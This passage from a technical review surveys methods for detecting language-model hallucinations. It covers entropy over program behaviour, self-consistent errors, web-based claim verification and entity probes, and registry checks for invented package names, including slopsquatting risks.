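The second case shows a danger in weighting programs by probability. The three CodeGen programs had normalized weights of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, for which the standard formula −Σ p log p gives only about 0.005 nats. The model therefore looks almost certain, even though its three programs behave differently. Sharma and David's printed formula adds up −log p without multiplying each term by p, which gives about 17. They also tried equal weights, for which the standard formula gives 1.10, and found that these worked about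 as well as the probabilities, so equal weights seem the safer choice. They describe the correlation between uncertainty and correctness as strong in their abstract but weak in their list of contributions, so the overall strength of their result is unclear.

Symbolic execution did poorly in a later comparison, *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Without manually written limits on the inputs, it explored impossible cases such as arrays of negative length. On complex programs it often reached its 30-second time limit, and the method then treated the programs as equivalent.

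### Identical outputs on shared inputs

Wei and colleagues got their best results by running all the sampled programs on the same inputs, written by another language model, and grouping programs that gave the same output on every input. On four representative models, entropy over these groups tracked correctness more closely than entropy based on NLI, code embeddings, textual similarity or symbolic execution.

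They also tested whether the scores could help a user decide which programs to accept. At a threshold that accepts 5% of failing programs, NLI grouping accepted about 5% of the correct ones for each of three models, the same as random choice. Grouping by outputs accepted 18% to 41% of the correct programs. The NLI result independently supports Bouchard and colleagues' finding that NLI grouping fails on code.

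Running programs on shared inputs requires less than a test suite does, because nobody has to supply the expected outputs. But the code must be safe to run, and the inputs must expose the differences between programs. In the example with five programs, the list [4, −1] doesn't distinguish the correct programs from the one that allows an empty run, so a detector that tried only that list would sort the programs into a group of four and a group of one.

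### Distances between groups

Entropy treats two groups of programs that differ on one input in ten the same as two groups that differ on every input. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) instead measures the distance between two groups as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, with reduced penalties for some pairs of crashes. Its main score adds up the distances from the group containing the program the user will see to each other group, weighting each distance by the other group's share of the samples.

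On the two lists in the earlier table, a correct program is at distance 1 from the program that ignores the even-length rule and 0.5 from the one that allows an empty run. If the user receives a correct program, the score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the user receives the program that ignores the rule, the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Entropy is 0.95 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which program the user receives.

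Using ten programs and ten inputs per problem, He and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 for four models on the Python benchmark that Bouchard and colleagues also used. They made the inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs. When they generated inputs without using the test inputs, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.787. On BigCodeBench, where a task can have many valid outputs, its AUROC was 0.668 even after they changed the grouping to allow for this.

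It is unclear how much the distances themselves contribute. He and colleagues compared their score with an entropy based on groups judged by a language model, which reached 0.607 for GPT-4o-mini. Bouchard and colleagues report 0.859 for apparently the same method, with the same model and benchmark. Temperature, a setting that controls how random the samples are, probably doesn't explain the gap. The studies used different temperatures, but He and colleagues' own score changed by less than 0.08 when they varied the setting. The instructions to the judge may be responsible.

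He and colleagues' results may also contain an error. For HonestCoder, another baseline, they list figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini that are identical to three decimals, although the two models solved 31% and 49% of the problems. The baselines are therefore a weak basis for comparison.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

If a task has only one correct behaviour, programs that behave differently can't all be correct. When five programs split by behaviour into groups of three, one and one, at least two are wrong. But agreement doesn't show that the programs are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit and said their method isn't meant to detect consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

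Tan, Sun and colleagues measured the problem for factual answers in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They then tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples, mixing each set with an equal number of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained and tested the probes on the same dataset.

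| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples all agreed, so the semantic entropy of these errors is close to zero. Samples for correct answers sometimes differ, so an AUROC below 0.5 is expected for semantic entropy. The other rows are more informative because this selection does not force those detectors to fail. They all lose accuracy, but the probe remains useful, so the activations must contain some information about these errors that the samples do not.

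In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors fell sharply with model size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As a model improves, self-consistent errors make up a growing share of its remaining mistakes, so a detector based on agreement can catch a smaller share of them. Tan and colleagues didn't test frontier models, so it is unknown whether the pattern continues there.

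For code, Wei and colleagues had two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, write six programs for each problem in the easy part of the Python benchmark. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, at least five programs had the same wrong behaviour in 31% of problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

Their later experiment on accepting programs suggests the same thing. For two of the three models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct programs accepted at a 10% error rate is almost exactly twice the share at 5%. Interpolation produces this pattern when more than 10% of the failing problems are tied at the lowest entropy. If such a tie exists, no threshold on entropy alone could bring the error rate down to 5% for those models, because even the strictest threshold would accept every tied problem.

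### Asking a second model

Both teams propose adding a second model because they assume that different models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Wei and colleagues took three programs each from GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, a dominant wrong group appeared in only 6% of the problems.

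Wei and colleagues average the two models' distributions over groups and compute the entropy of the result. This entropy equals the average of the two models' separate entropies plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the models disagree. Suppose each model always writes one program of its own, and the two programs behave differently. Each model's entropy is 0, but the combined entropy is log 2 (0.69 nats), so the detector raises an alarm. It would raise the same alarm if one of the models were always right, because disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

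At the threshold that accepts 5% of failing programs, adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B raised the share of correct programs accepted from 40% to 72%, and adding Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-Coder-30B raised it from 18% to 49%. These gains are somewhat hard to interpret because the final program can come from either model, so the one-model and two-model detectors are not evaluated on the same outputs. Adding gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-120B did not help, as the correlation between entropy and correctness stayed at about −0.67.

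Tan and colleagues give the first model's answer to the second model, instead of having the second model generate its own, and score the answer with a probe on the second model's activations. The final score is a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from the probe on the first model. On self-consistent errors, AUROCs rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Much of this gain may come from the second model's knowledge rather than from its making different mistakes. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, its own probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family, raised this only to 0.845. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, and combining it with Qwen2.5-7B's probe added just 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave Qwen2.5-7B no weight. The remedy is most effective when a much stronger model is available to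 check the answers, and in that case a user might prefer to ask the stronger model the question directly.

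## Checking factual claims against evidence in the world

If a model gives the same false answer in every sample, a detector that looks for disagreement between samples will miss it. But the answer still conflicts with outside sources, which a detector can search each time it checks an answer. Researchers can also search once to label training data for a probe, which then runs without searching. Estimating how much the model has learned about the subject takes even less work, but relies on the assumption that models make more mistakes about obscure people and papers than about famous ones.

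### From an answer to a verdict on each claim

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single label for a whole answer is not very informative. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which they applied to biographies. It breaks a text into atomic facts (statements that each contain one piece of information) and checks each one separately. Most later verifiers use the same approach.

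Suppose a user asks about the founder of Zara and a model answers, "Amancio Ortega never finished high school. He founded Zara in 1985." A verifier could process this in five steps:

1. Split the answer into two claims, one about Ortega's schooling and one about Zara.
2. Rewrite the second claim as "Amancio Ortega founded Zara in 1985", because a search engine can't tell who "he" is.
3. Discard anything that no source could confirm. Both claims stay, but a sentence such as "His story is inspiring" would go.
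4. Search for evidence on each claim.
5. Compare each claim with the evidence. Biographies support the claim about Ortega's schooling, but they date the first Zara shop to 1975, so the verifier rejects the claim about 1985.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Ortega set up Inditex, Zara's parent company, in 1985, so a search result may well show that year beside his name, and a careless judge would accept the claim.

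*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how the early steps changed. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) extended the method beyond biographies and added two steps, one to rewrite vague references and another to remove irrelevant claims. According to the VeriScore paper (2024), the relevance check also removed many claims that a search could have verified. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences as context, so it needs no separate rewriting step. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) prefers VeriScore partly because it searches Google instead of Wikipedia and so covers more topics.

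*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes how VeriScore also combines the verdicts into a score for the whole answer. Precision is P = S/|A|, where S is the number of claims that the evidence supports and |A| is the total number of claims. Recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of correct claims expected from a good answer in that field. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

For the answer about Ortega, P is 1/2. If K is 4, R is 1/4 and the score is 0.33. If the model had left out the false date, P would be 1, R would still be 1/4, and the score would rise to 0.40. Without recall, a model could get a perfect score by making only one safe claim. Because K is only an estimate, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* replaces recall with the number of supported claims. A hallucination detector needs neither recall nor this count, since its user wants to know which claim is wrong.

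### What newer verifiers cost and how often they agree with people

Checking every claim separately is slow. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and language model calls. Two claims about the same subject may also trigger nearly the same search twice.

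Newer verifiers are designed to reduce this work. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the checking model is already confident. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, stores evidence for reuse, and searches only for claims it can't settle confidently. Skipping searches saves money but brings back a problem from the previous section. A checking model that has learned a common misconception may confidently approve the claims that most need a search.

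Other changes concern the quality of the evidence. SAFE searches up to five times for each claim, but it reads only the snippets on Google's results page, so it misses evidence in a table or deep in a PDF. The judge in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) opens the sources. A language model plans the searches, also up to five for each claim, and stops when it has enough evidence. In each round it typically chooses up to two web pages and one PDF to read in full. The judge keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total, and gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can run its own web searches.

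Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with two postgraduate students, who spent around ten hours on ten answers to research questions. The table gives the share of claims on which each judge's label matched the one both students accepted.

| Judge | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
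| Judge that reads full sources | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| One student compared with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The ten answers contained about 120 claims, so the new judge was right about support on only three or four more claims than the OpenAI model and six or seven more than SAFE, which is too few to rank them reliably. The explanation for its lead over SAFE is more convincing than the size of the lead, since SAFE had not retrieved enough text to decide in half of the cases where it was wrong about support and the new judge was right.

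The search fees for these ten answers came to about $0.11, or a tenth of a cent per claim. Most of the remaining cost was for GPT-5-mini, the language model that judges the claims. In total, the judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search and took roughly as long. The judge is affordable for auditing a legal memo, but a chat service could not easily run it on every sentence before showing the answer to the user.

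### Error rates in law, research, medicine and code

Fan and colleagues built their judge because models already do well on older tests of factual accuracy. GPT-5-thinking with web search correctly answers 95.1% of the short questions in SimpleQA, and about 3% of that test's reference answers are probably faulty. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, about 1% of the GPT-5 family's claims contain errors, even without web search.

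Fan and colleagues' benchmark has 950 conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Each starts with a prepared question, and another language model then writes two follow-up questions. The models being tested have to cite a source for every factual claim. They count a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist as described or doesn't fully support the claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the three non-programming fields and sampled five claims per answer. They ran all 200 programming conversations.

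The table gives the hallucination rates for some of the 17 configurations they tested. All the models date from 2025.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
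| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

The code column gives the share of whole answers that contain a hallucination, while the other columns give the share of individual claims that fail. Code is judged by the whole answer because a function may be defined elsewhere in it, and searching the web for the function's name alone would wrongly suggest that it doesn't exist. The judge marks an answer as a hallucination if it finds at least one invented package, installation command or function call. Package registries offer a more direct check on some of these names. If 30% of claims failed independently, 83% of answers with five claims would contain at least one failure. The table therefore doesn't show that models are more reliable at code than at medicine, and the benchmark's overall average mixes two units.

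Web search helped greatly with research and medicine but less consistently elsewhere. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.2-thinking on law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on code with search than without it.

On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Even when the reference was sound, the source often did not contain the claim. Among GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a sound reference, this happened for about 66% without search and 49% with it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 74% and 24%.

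Fan and colleagues suggest that Claude cites encyclopedias more often, while GPT cites more research papers, many of them PDFs that it can't open from a link. GPT-5.2-thinking may therefore be describing papers whose text it hasn't read, so its higher rate may reflect its search tool more than its knowledge.

Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Error rates rose with each turn except in programming, where they fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

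### How a lookup can give the wrong verdict

Sometimes the evidence exists but the search doesn't find it. One claim in the research set was that leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, could contribute to a rare decay of B mesons. The cited review discusses this explicitly, but SAFE's search returned only snippets that described the review in general terms, and SAFE rejected the claim. The judge that read the full text accepted it. But the same judge rejected a citation to a real US appeals court decision because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers online. A human annotator found that they were correct.

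A source can be wrong or out of date. The judge checks only whether the source supports a claim, so a claim that accurately repeats the source's error will pass. The medical questions come from guidelines published before 2023. If a health authority has since revised a guideline, a model that accurately cites the old version gives bad advice even though its answer is grounded. A verifier that searches the open web could instead reject a correct quotation from the old guideline because it finds the new one. To handle such cases, a verifier needs the date the claim refers to, which the claim often doesn't include.

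A search can support a claim, contradict it or leave the matter open, and the most common misreading is to treat "unsupported" as "false". If the verifier finds no page that dates the founding of Zara, the search gives no evidence about whether 1985 is right. *DeepFact* (2026) initially uses three labels (supported, inconclusive and contradictory) for several of the verifiers it compares, then merges the last two into "unsupported" for the final evaluation. This makes the verifiers easier to compare, since SAFE doesn't separate the two, but it gives a false claim and an obscure true one the same label.

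Fan and colleagues' rules are stricter still. Their judge must reject a reference if any detail in it is wrong, and a claim with a rejected reference automatically counts as a hallucination. The judge rejected one citation because the model gave the paper's last page as 644 instead of 645. A claim also fails if its source supports only part of it. In one case, a model summarized a psychologist's book on learning from struggle and added sample questions a physics teacher might ask. The judge rejected the claim because the questions aren't in the book, but the OpenAI model and the human annotators accepted them as illustrations.

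A rate of 84% therefore means that a reader who followed the citations would fail to find full support for 84% of the model's statements about research, not that 84% of those statements are false. This standard is reasonable for a lawyer who has to file the citations, but a detector of false statements that used it would produce many false alarms.

### Training a probe on labels from web searches

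Obeso and colleagues use web searches only to create training labels. They target fabricated entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these can be matched to exact words in the model's output, unlike claims that have been rewritten. A probe can therefore learn to score each token as the model writes it.

Claude Sonnet 4 with web search marked the entities in long answers to questions about medicine, law, history, research papers and famous people. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the last two labels count as hallucinations. An entity has to be correct in context, so a real date attached to the wrong event is also a hallucination.

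For each token, a linear probe takes the activations h from a layer near the end of the model and computes a probability σ(w·h + b), where the weights w and bias b are learned in training and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. If the model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the error may be only in the final digits, and averaging over the phrase would dilute the signal. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's layers, which can slightly change what the model writes.

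Semantic entropy must be adapted for long answers. Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before an entity, have the model write ten continuations from there, and compute their semantic entropy. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and then Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.89, 0.90 |
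| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.86, 0.87 | 0.90, 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.98 |

Both probes beat semantic entropy by a wide margin on long answers, including the medical ones, which were not in the training data. One likely reason is that a sentence can continue in many correct ways. After "She worked with", a model may name five different real colleagues in five samples, which produces high entropy without any error. Disagreement between samples is a better sign of error on short questions, which usually have one right answer. Asking the model whether a sentence contains a hallucination also works less well on long answers, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA.

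The TriviaQA scores probably overstate every method's performance, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which removed the borderline cases.

### How reliable the labels are

A human annotator who did their own searches agreed with Claude's labels on 42 of 50 entities. For a larger test, Obeso and colleagues rewrote Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. Claude found 729 of them (80.6%) and missed the other 175 because it didn't mark them; every inserted error it did mark, it labelled correctly. It also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinations.

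This second kind of mistake has a large effect when most entities are real. Suppose 20 of 100 entities are fabricated and Claude labels all 20 correctly. It would also label about 13 of the 80 real ones as hallucinations, so nearly 40% of the entities labeled as hallucinations would be real. The actual share could be higher, since facts from Wikipedia are easier to find than most.

Claude probably misses evidence most often for obscure facts, which the model being probed is also likely to represent as unfamiliar. A probe could then score well partly by detecting obscurity instead of falsehood. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 answers, and the AUROCs rose by about 0.01. This suggests the result doesn't depend on one annotating model, but both annotators rely on web searches and would tend to miss the same obscure facts.

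The probes also aren't designed to find false connections between real things. For example, a model might write that the US Senate never ratified a treaty because a certain senator opposed it, when the treaty and the senator are real but the link between them is not. The training data include some of these errors because Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase.

### Transfer to other models, shorter answers and mathematics

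A probe can also check text that another model generated, if the model it was trained on processes the text first. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and tested each probe on the other models' answers. AUROCs were mostly within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model's own answers. Probes on larger models did better on answers from all the models, and answers from smaller models were easier to check.

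This implies that most of the signal isn't the writing model's internal uncertainty, because the reading model has no access to it. The reading model may instead be comparing the text with its own stored knowledge. If so, larger models are better readers because they store more knowledge, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding when they added a probe on a second model. However, larger models also have larger LoRA additions, and the comparison doesn't control for this.

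Linear probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. When tested on TriviaQA, a probe trained only on long answers scores within 0.05 of one trained on TriviaQA. When tested on long answers, a probe trained only on TriviaQA scores about 0.10 below one trained on long answers, regardless of how many short examples it was trained on. Labels for short answers are much easier to produce because they come from a list of known answers, so many detectors are trained on the data that transfers worse.

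Obeso and colleagues also tested the probes on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, which has no entities to fabricate. They used the highest token score in each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The LoRA probes scored 0.88 on both Llama models. The linear probe beat semantic entropy by 0.86 to 0.79 on the 70B model but was marginally worse on the 8B model, at 0.845 to 0.852.

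The result suggests that the probes learned something broader than how to detect invented names. Solution length may also contribute to their score. The highest of 800 token scores tends to be higher than the highest of 200, and models tend to write longer solutions to harder problems, which they more often get wrong. Token perplexity, scored in the same way, reached 0.71 and 0.78 without any training. Comparing solutions of similar length would show how much of the probes' score remains once length is controlled for.

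Even on factual answers, the probes aren't accurate enough to use without human oversight. At a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the best ones catch about 70% of hallucinated ones. In an answer with 20 supported and 10 hallucinated entities, a user would see nine warnings, two of them false, and three hallucinations would go unflagged. When Obeso and colleagues used the probe to stop the model's answer and return "I don't know", reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

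### Popularity and other signs of familiarity

Researchers often estimate a model's familiarity with a fact from public signs of popularity, such as whether a person has a Wikipedia page or how often other papers cite a paper. Zhao and colleagues (2024), as cited by Fan and colleagues, found more hallucinations about entities without Wikipedia pages. The most direct measure would be how often the fact appears in the model's training text, but most developers don't publish that text. Even if they did, counting how often a name appears wouldn't show whether the text contains the particular fact about it.

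Fan and colleagues tested the effect of obscurity with 350 short questions. Some were about real but little-known things, such as a painting in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about invented paintings and papers. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented items, but they tended to answer those about the obscure real ones and get them wrong.

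Fan and colleagues suggest that training data contains some information about an obscure painting, enough to prompt a model to guess but not enough to make the guess correct, and none about an invented one. If this is right, errors are most common at intermediate familiarity, where the model has learned a name but little else about it.

A similar signal exists inside the model. Obeso and colleagues report that Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues (both 2025) found directions in a model's activations that correspond to whether it knows an entity. These directions also influence whether the model answers or declines, which limits their use for detecting hallucinations. If a weak signal makes the model decline, the wrong answers that reach the user come disproportionately from cases where the signal was strong enough for the model to answer.

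Like semantic entropy, popularity applies to the question, not the answer. It may help in choosing which questions to check with a web search, but it can't be used to tell which answer to reject.

### Errors about facts the model knows

Familiarity does not help when the model knows the fact and still gets it wrong. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often this happens with Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked each model thousands of questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which is based on real search queries, and collected six answers to each. If all six matched the reference answer, they assumed the model knew the fact. They then asked the same questions with a different introduction, such as one telling the model to be accurate, and counted any answer that differed from the reference as a hallucination.

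The models now gave a wrong answer to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after being instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Greenland is well known, so a check based on its popularity or on internal signs that the model knows it would probably miss this error.

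Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models had the knowledge by using steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the model towards true answers. Steering adds no outside information, so it should mainly help where the model already has the fact. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had shown they could answer, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly. This difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering failed to correct most errors of either kind.

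Models make some of these errors with high confidence. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts counted as confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Given the error rates above, confident errors occur on very roughly 0.3% to 6% of the questions that a model can answer.

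Models trained to follow instructions may assign higher probabilities to their errors. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9.

Methods that decline to answer when confidence is low worked well on average but much less well on these confident errors. Linear probes on the activations lost little accuracy on them. Increasing the share of confident errors in the probe's training data to 65% improved the results by a further 1 to 5 points over existing methods. A probe trained on errors from one introduction also worked on errors from another, losing less than five points. The activations at the end of the answer seem to contain information that the output probabilities don't, as they did for the self-consistent errors in the previous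 section.

The three models rarely failed on the same questions. Of the questions that two models both knew but at least one got wrong, only 9% to 16% were missed by both. A second model would therefore catch many of these errors even if it knew no more than the first.

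## Checking that the packages and functions named in code exist

The line `import pandas` works only if a module called `pandas` exists, and `pandas.read_csv(path)` works only if that module has a function called `read_csv`. A detector can check whether a package exists by looking it up in a registry, the list of packages that an installer can download, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. This lookup gives a definite answer, unlike the web searches used by Fan and colleagues' judge. If PyPI has no package with a given name, `pip install` can't fetch one from there.

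### From an import statement to a registry lookup

Suppose a model writes a Python program that begins with `import json`, `import yaml` and `import vectorcache`. A detector can check it in five steps:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, which separates import statements from comments and other text.
2. Extract the top-level module name from each import. For example, `import numpy as np` gives `numpy`, not `np`.
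3. Drop modules from the standard library, which comes with Python. This removes `json`.
4. Map each module name to the package that supplies it. The module `yaml` comes from a package called PyYAML.
5. Query the registry. PyPI returns the status code 200 for PyYAML, which exists, and 404 for `vectorcache`, which doesn't, so the detector flags only `vectorcache`.

A lookup that skips the fourth step searches PyPI for a package called `yaml`, finds none and flags a correct line of code. Skipping the third step also causes many false alarms. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), skipping it raised the measured rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 32.3%, averaged over eight models.

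Mistakes in the first two steps can do even more damage. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a system that rejects code with a flagged package and asks the model to try again. Their first version searched the whole response for text patterns, so it mistook abbreviations such as `np` and ordinary words such as "github" for package names. The model failed to produce acceptable code within its allowed attempts on 79% of prompts. This fell to 57% after they switched to a syntax tree and to 30% after they added a map of 24 module names and fixed a software mismatch. The three versions were tested on overlapping but not identical sets of prompts, but detector mistakes probably caused more than half of the original failures.

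### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025) is the best-known measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. In 576,000 code samples generated with 16 models, an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with the same prompts on five newer models, which produced 199,840 responses in April 2026. The prompts were about 40,000 programming questions, half from Stack Overflow and half written by language models. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name that someone registered after the model wrote it still counted as a hallucination.

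| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention. Its rate per response is the lowest, largely because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. All five rates per mention fall between the rates of the best commercial model (3.59%) and the average commercial model (5.2%) in the 2025 study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with downloadable weights, is no longer far behind the others. Small open models may still be far behind, given the 24.7% average above, although that figure comes from different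 prompts.

The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. The models also worked without tools, whereas a coding agent that tries to install a nonexistent package would get an error and could correct itself.

All five models invented the same 104 names. An earlier version of this list wrongly included 26 names that appeared only in correct import statements, the same mistake as flagging `import yaml`. The corrected study probably still contains a few such errors, because its map covers only about 1,157 modules.

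How often models invent packages depends heavily on what users ask for. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found no invented packages in 1,134 programs that six models wrote for BigCodeBench, a benchmark of ordinary tasks with well-known libraries. When the prompts named obscure or invented libraries, 244 of 600 programs imported a package that didn't exist. A package detector would therefore rarely raise a correct alarm on routine work, and even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

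### When someone registers an invented name

An attacker who notices that models often suggest a package that doesn't exist can upload malicious code to PyPI under that name. The next developer who follows a model's suggestion then installs it. Researchers call this slopsquatting. The PyPI lookup now returns 200, so the detector stops flagging the name even though the package is malicious.

By November 2026, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 package names that the models in Churilov's study had invented in April. One package had carried malware, which npm removed, one was openly registered to reserve the name, and one was empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. About 1% of the names were therefore registered, but the rate of attacks is unknown. Churilov's list of the names that all five models invented was accidentally public for those six months, but only one name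 on it was registered then. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect of publication.

The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had removed as malware. npm keeps harmless placeholders under 13 of these names, so a simple existence check would accept them.

A second model could catch many invented package names, because any two of the five models had, on average, only 22% of their combined invented names in common. It would be less useful for the 104 names that all five invented. These are also the best targets for an attacker, because registering one could reach users of four companies' models, although registry rules block some of them.

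### Registered names that still look suspicious

Raj and Sahu added a classifier that examines packages that do exist, to catch invented names that are already registered. They tested the detector on code that two Llama models wrote for 300 prompts, about a third of which were designed to provoke hallucinations. It flagged 179 of 823 package mentions, and 90 of those were names already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the models' hallucinations were already registered as squats or low-quality lookalikes.

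Sorting the flags by name gives a different picture:

| Flagged name | Flags | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not on PyPI | 89 | `embedflow`, `vectorcache` |
| On PyPI, and used as a module name by a known project | 54 | `pil`, `faiss`, `skimage` |
| On PyPI, and described by Raj and Sahu as ambiguous | 8 | `taskgraph`, `graphbrain` |
| On PyPI, with no known project identified | 6 | `fastyaml`, `fastvector` |
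| On PyPI, but not named in the paper | 22 | |

The name `pil` accounts for 36 flags. `PIL` is the module name of Pillow, an image library, so `import PIL` is correct code, but `pip install pil` is a mistake because it specifies a different package. Raj and Sahu's map links the module to Pillow, but their detector uses the map only after a 404, so that a package an attacker registers under a module's name isn't accepted because of the map. Since PyPI has an entry for `pil`, the detector doesn't use the map and can flag a correct import.

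The published counts don't separate imports from install commands, so they don't show how many of the 54 flags were false alarms. Only the remaining 36 flags, a fifth of the total, could plausibly be invented names that someone has registered. Raj and Sahu haven't inspected all of these packages, and they note that one, `taskgraph`, belongs to a Mozilla project.

The classifier relies mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. A one-line rule based on these two properties worked as well as the full classifier in Raj and Sahu's tests, which had only 2 to 12 hallucinated examples per model. PyPI's public interface generally doesn't show the number of maintainers, and an attacker can easily add a GitHub link. The tests didn't include attackers who fake the metadata.

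### Turning registry and metadata evidence into a probability

Hillah and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability that a package is either nonexistent or registered by an attacker. Each rule starts with a Beta(α, β) distribution, which is equivalent to having seen α correct flags and β false ones. The distribution's mean is α/(α + β).

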